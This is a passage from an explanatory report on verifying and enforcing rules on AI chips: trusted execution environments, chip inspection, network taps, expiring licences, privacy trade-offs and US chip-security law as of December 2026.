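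Sharing control of the keys would reduce the danger. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to revoke the manufacturer's authority to approve system software and transfer it to a verifier the parties choose. The parties could also require signatures from both sides to approve firmware. They could agree on the correct measurement by jointly simulating a compliant start-up inside a TEE that both trust.

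None of this helps if the manufacturer kept copies of the chips' secret keys. The parties would have to oversee how each chip gets its key, or have chips generate new keys after delivery in a way that both sides can check.

### Checking what is inside the chip

A manufacturer could also build a flaw into the circuits. Baker and colleagues propose that the manufacturer disclose the design of the security components so that both sides can look for back doors. Inspectors would then check real chips against the design. Specialists would take a random sample, strip each chip layer by layer and photograph the layers with an electron microscope. Companies already do this to investigate faulty chips and patent disputes.

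Photographing a chip's circuit layer by layer destroys the chip, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. Inspectors could save time by scanning only the security module and by working on different layers of several identical chips at once. They would still need a reliable way to tell whether the photographed circuit matches the published design, which is an open research problem. They would also have to confirm that the rest of the chip uses the security module, because a manufacturer could include a module that matches the design but leave it unused.

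However, a hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Misusing a signing key would probably take fewer people, so a verifier would be less likely to hear about it from a whistleblower.

Openness would also help with ordinary mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technology. They found that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that leading AI chips lack a separate module devoted to security. NVIDIA's GPUs use a processor that also handles other tasks. Outsiders have also had little information about the design. To give later security research a starting point, *Blueprint,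 Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) had to piece together how NVIDIA's GPU protections work. The shortage of published attacks on the GPU itself is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

Sustained effort can make hardware harder for its owner to subvert. Until the mid-2010s, iPhone owners could often bypass secure boot, but by 2024 publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding flaws in AI chips and a government programme of test attacks. For the software that runs beneath everything else, Baker and colleagues favour a small open-source hypervisor. It would have tens of thousands of lines of code, instead of the millions in Linux, so people could audit it thoroughly and perhaps prove it correct.

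Commercial pressure works against security, since customers pay for speed and a security fix can delay a product. The weakness that TEE.fail exploits is an example. Intel's earlier design for personal computers resisted this type of attack but could encrypt only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a weaker form of encryption.

Mistakes in hardware are also expensive to correct, because the owner often has to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost with 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023:

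4 million chips × $30,000 = $120 billion

NVIDIA's sales have grown quickly since then, so replacing every AI chip now in use would probably cost more. Operators could spread the expense by replacing chips only as they wear out, but then the verifier couldn't rely on part of the fleet for several years.

### Devices outside the chip

Much of the difficulty comes from using the same chip to do the AI work and report on it. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices, which can be simple, slow and built for security alone. Both sides could agree on one open design, watch the devices being made and take a sample apart. Operators could add many of them to existing servers without replacing the AI chips.

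A network tap copies some of the data passing between machines so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work. Traffic between servers can reach about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the tap has to sample. Tapping the links between individual GPUs would reveal more, but those links are even faster, and NVIDIA would have to redesign proprietary parts. Taps also conflict with confidential computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes encrypted GPU links as one of Blackwell's main security improvements, but a tap on an encrypted link is of little use unless the prover shares the key.

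Power sensors avoid that conflict. If a cluster uses more electricity or time than its declared jobs should need, it may also be running undeclared work. But the estimate is rough, and a prover could hide 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre within the margin of error. That would be enough to exceed MIRI's proposed limit in about four months.

The verifier could also rerun random pieces of the declared work on a small trusted cluster and check whether the results match. The verifier would supply and guard the chips, and the prover would control what information leaves the cluster. A prover may be able to fake results that pass a partial rerun, so researchers still need better tests for forged work.

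The best-known proposal of this kind is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Recent versions centre on network taps, while earlier ones placed a whole server in a tamper-proof enclosure that would also block forbidden work. The devices still need protection from the prover, and the prover needs assurance that they aren't being used to spy on it. Precise monitoring might take one device per AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

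### How long hardening would take

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers the engineering needed to make AI chips adequately secure, with leading firms working on it in earnest. It excludes the time needed to manufacture the chips and install them everywhere. If firms began in January 2027, and data centres took five years after that work was finished to replace their old chips, the replacement would be complete between mid-2033 and early 2036.

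CNAS proposes firmware updates for exported chips as a first step, before any tamper-evident or tamper-proof design is ready. Early versions would suit cooperative companies and places that inspectors can visit. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could circumvent both chip features and outside devices until researchers make substantial progress. Methods that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, could start earlier because they need no new hardware.

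## Privacy, trade secrets and the power to switch chips off

Some objections to these checks would remain even with better hardware, because everyone involved has secrets to keep. Users do not want strangers to read their conversations with a model. The developer wants to protect its weights and the methods that make its models cheap to run. The verifier has to hide its test questions from the developer.

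### Keeping everyone's secrets in one TEE

In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs treat protecting the user's data and protecting the model as separate aims. A bank that installs another company's model on its own servers already controls its data, so the system only has to hide the weights from the bank. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own machines only has to hide the conversations.

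Protecting both is difficult because the computation needs the weights and the question unencrypted in the same place. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore rely on a program that all sides inspect in advance. It loads a model, runs it and returns the answer, and it contains no secrets. As in NVIDIA's arrangement, the developer's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights only after attestation succeeds, and the user's app makes the same check before it sends the question. The program also creates a temporary pair of keys inside the TEE and puts the public one in the attestation report, so that only that TEE can decrypt what the server and the app send.

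The design does not include a verifier, but the procedure could be extended to include one. The verifier would encrypt its test questions for the TEE, and the program would run the tests and release only a pass or fail result. The British and Singaporean trials of joint testing used a similar arrangement.

Releasing only a one-bit verdict protects the model's weights well. A dishonest test could make the verdict depend on one chosen bit of the weights, but 400 gigabytes of weights contain 3.2 trillion bits, so copying them this way would take 3.2 trillion runs. The limit protects users less well, because one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular person asked about a banned book. Users therefore depend on the agreed program not answering such questions.

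If the cloud company hosts the developer's key server, someone who takes over the developer's cloud account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights elsewhere. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's advice to generate and keep the key inside a TEE. They add that a developer could also train such a model inside TEEs, so that even its own staff never hold a readable copy.

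This last option could give a verifier leverage it otherwise lacks. A developer with a readable copy of its weights can run them anywhere. If every copy is encrypted and the verifier controls part of the key, the developer can run the model only in the approved program. The verifier could also stop the model from running at all.

### Whether checking requires watching

Gloria Z argues that preventing misuse doesn't require giving up privacy. A rule can require every conversation to pass through a safety filter inside the TEE. If the filter flags something, the program can send it to another private system, which decides what to do under its own privacy rules. An outside service can confirm that a user is an adult without telling the AI company who the user is. The auditor checks that the measured code includes these steps without reading any chats. Gloria Z adds that outsiders could use the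 same kind of audit to check that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance.

If the hardware is sound, this argument works for the content of conversations, but less well for metadata, such as when messages arrive, how long they are and how busy a server is. Someone who knows that a person sent a message at 9:02 can look for the server that became busy at 9:02. Relays that hide the sender make this harder, and so does a design that prevents the operator from steering one person's messages to a compromised machine.

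Verification can expose more information. A verifier wants to compare each chip's workload with the declared jobs. Processors have counters that record how hard they worked, but the CounterSEVeillance attacks used such counters to recover secrets, because some operations depend on the data being processed. Daily totals would reveal less about users, but they would also make it harder to tell training from inference by the pattern of activity.

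Trade secrets are a separate problem because outsiders have to inspect the code. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program is generic, and the model's architecture arrives encrypted along with the weights. Gloria Z is unsure whether this would work for real systems. An inspector loses little when the numbers in ordinary arithmetic are hidden, but inference software is complicated, and an inspector may be unable to judge it with parts missing. Google's double-blind test of Gemini somewhat supports this doubt, because the testers had to accept not seeing all the code.

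Surveillance is a harder problem. Software that searches every chat for bomb-making instructions can be changed to search for criticism of the government, and the chip will attest to either version. If the code is public, a secret change will show up as a new measurement, but this does not help against a government that orders the change openly. The developer may also reasonably keep the filter's weights confidential to stop people from probing it for gaps. Outsiders would then know that the filter had changed but not what it was searching for.

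Verification is therefore compatible with privacy only if the measurements are coarse enough to protect users, and if the public can find out what the filter does and has some way to object to it.

### Licences that a chip needs to run

When a chip only reports, people decide how to respond to a violation. Enforcement builds part of that response into the hardware, which can disable the chip. In CNAS's design, a security module on each data-centre AI chip would check for up-to-date firmware and a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, and the chip would not work without both. The issuer could withhold renewal if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or refused a legally required check. RAND's related proposal, offline licensing, would let the owner load a signed licence without a network connection, and the chip would stop working once the licence was used up.

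Nobody needs to know what a chip computes to license it, so licensing can intrude less on privacy than verification does. But it gives the issuer much more power. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs with 30-day licences that expire at an even rate. If the issuer stops renewing them, about 333 GPUs will stop each day, and the whole data centre will be idle within a month. The issuer could do this to another country during a trade dispute without sending any commands to the machines. A cyberattack on the issuer might have the same effect. Longer licences would give the owner more warning, but would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

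The firmware check also gives power to whoever signs the firmware. CNAS considers it an advantage that users would have to install security fixes, and that governments could require the mechanism now and decide later how to use it. A foreign buyer may see this as a danger, because the signer can change the rules after the sale.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power. They advise caution with any verification mechanism that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. With expiring licences, the details of that approval matter a great deal, because chips stop if nobody acts. If a licence needs signatures from k of the n parties that hold keys, then:

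refusals needed to stop the chips = n − k + 1

If all five parties must sign to keep a data centre's chips running, any one of them can shut it down by refusing. Requiring only one signature prevents this, but it lets a single ally keep a cheater's chips running. If three signatures are required, the chips stop only when at least three parties refuse.

A treaty could instead let the verifier receive reports without being able to stop any chip. The verifier would have to respond to violations through diplomacy or sanctions, and a prover might finish training a forbidden model in the meantime. The prover could also stop sending reports. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusal to cooperate a violation, and that nuclear inspectors can treat such refusal as a sign of something worse.

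Limiting the scheme to large data centres would exempt home computers and small laboratories. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. CNAS's proposal would mainly cover data-centre chips, but it allows for limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs if the United States extends export controls to them, so the scheme could later extend to some home computers. The limit would also do little to protect users of a large data centre, who would lose their service if an issuer shut the data centre down.

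### The older objection to trusted computing

These worries are older than the debate about AI rules. When PC makers began adding security chips in the early 2000s under the name "trusted computing", the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing".

Critics of remote attestation argue that people expect to control the computers they own, but whoever holds the keys controls a computer secured against its owner. With copy protection, a film company encrypts a film and gives the decryption key only to players it approves. The player enforces the company's rules, so its owner can't make a copy even where the law allows one. Attestation extends this control to everything on the machine. A website's operator can turn away any computer running software the operator doesn't approve of, and the owner can no longer misreport what the computer is running. The critics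 add that no government has to make attestation compulsory, since people who refuse it will lose access to services they need.

The mechanism can also outlast the purpose people accepted it for. A chip that blocks unlicensed training today could block an opposition group's model after a change of government, and stronger hardware would make that block harder to resist.

Supporters of verification can accept much of this, since the owner is the party under suspicion and a report that the owner could forge would be useless. But they can object to the comparison with copy protection. A film company sets its terms alone, while states could negotiate a treaty, inspect the chip designs and share the keys. The owners would be companies and states with thousands of chips, rather than individual consumers. Attestation can also protect ordinary people from powerful organisations. For example, a phone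 can be designed not to send a message to a server whose software has changed.

Without verification, controls may also be more restrictive. Baker and colleagues note that US controls on exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries affect harmless uses as well as military ones. If the United States could verify how buyers used the chips, it might not need such broad bans.

This reply is fairly convincing for reports under shared keys. It is much weaker for licences that one government issues for chips in another country, because the issuer then has the same one-sided control as the film company. It also barely addresses the risk to citizens. Two governments that share the keys might both want a filter to search for political dissent, and neither would use its share to protect the people affected. Those people would have to rely on published code and their own courts.

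### The law in December 2026

No major law or international agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to require AI developers to attest to what their chips ran. The closest American measures concern where the chips are and who uses them.

A Commerce Department rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The licence is an ordinary legal permit, and the chips will run without it. The requirement depends on who the customer is and applies whatever the customer computes.

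NVIDIA went further on 30 November with its own rule. Cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its records feed into Commerce Department audits.

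The US Chip Security Act would put location checks into law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company attestations, and signals from the chips. A company attestation here is the company's own statement, which is much weaker evidence than a report signed by a chip.

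Some of the hardware used for remote attestation could also help show where a chip is. A server at a known place could send the chip a random number and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, but not what it was computing.

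The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking.

The bill has moved forward despite the industry's opposition. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, according to *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker who had to agree. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century,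 so the chip security bill has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so by 4 December.

Checks on what the chips compute would come later, if at all. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, the Commerce Department would have a year to study tamper prevention and workload verification. If it found them appropriate, it could require them within two years after the study. If the bill became law in December 2026, chipmakers might not have to add workload verification until December 2029.
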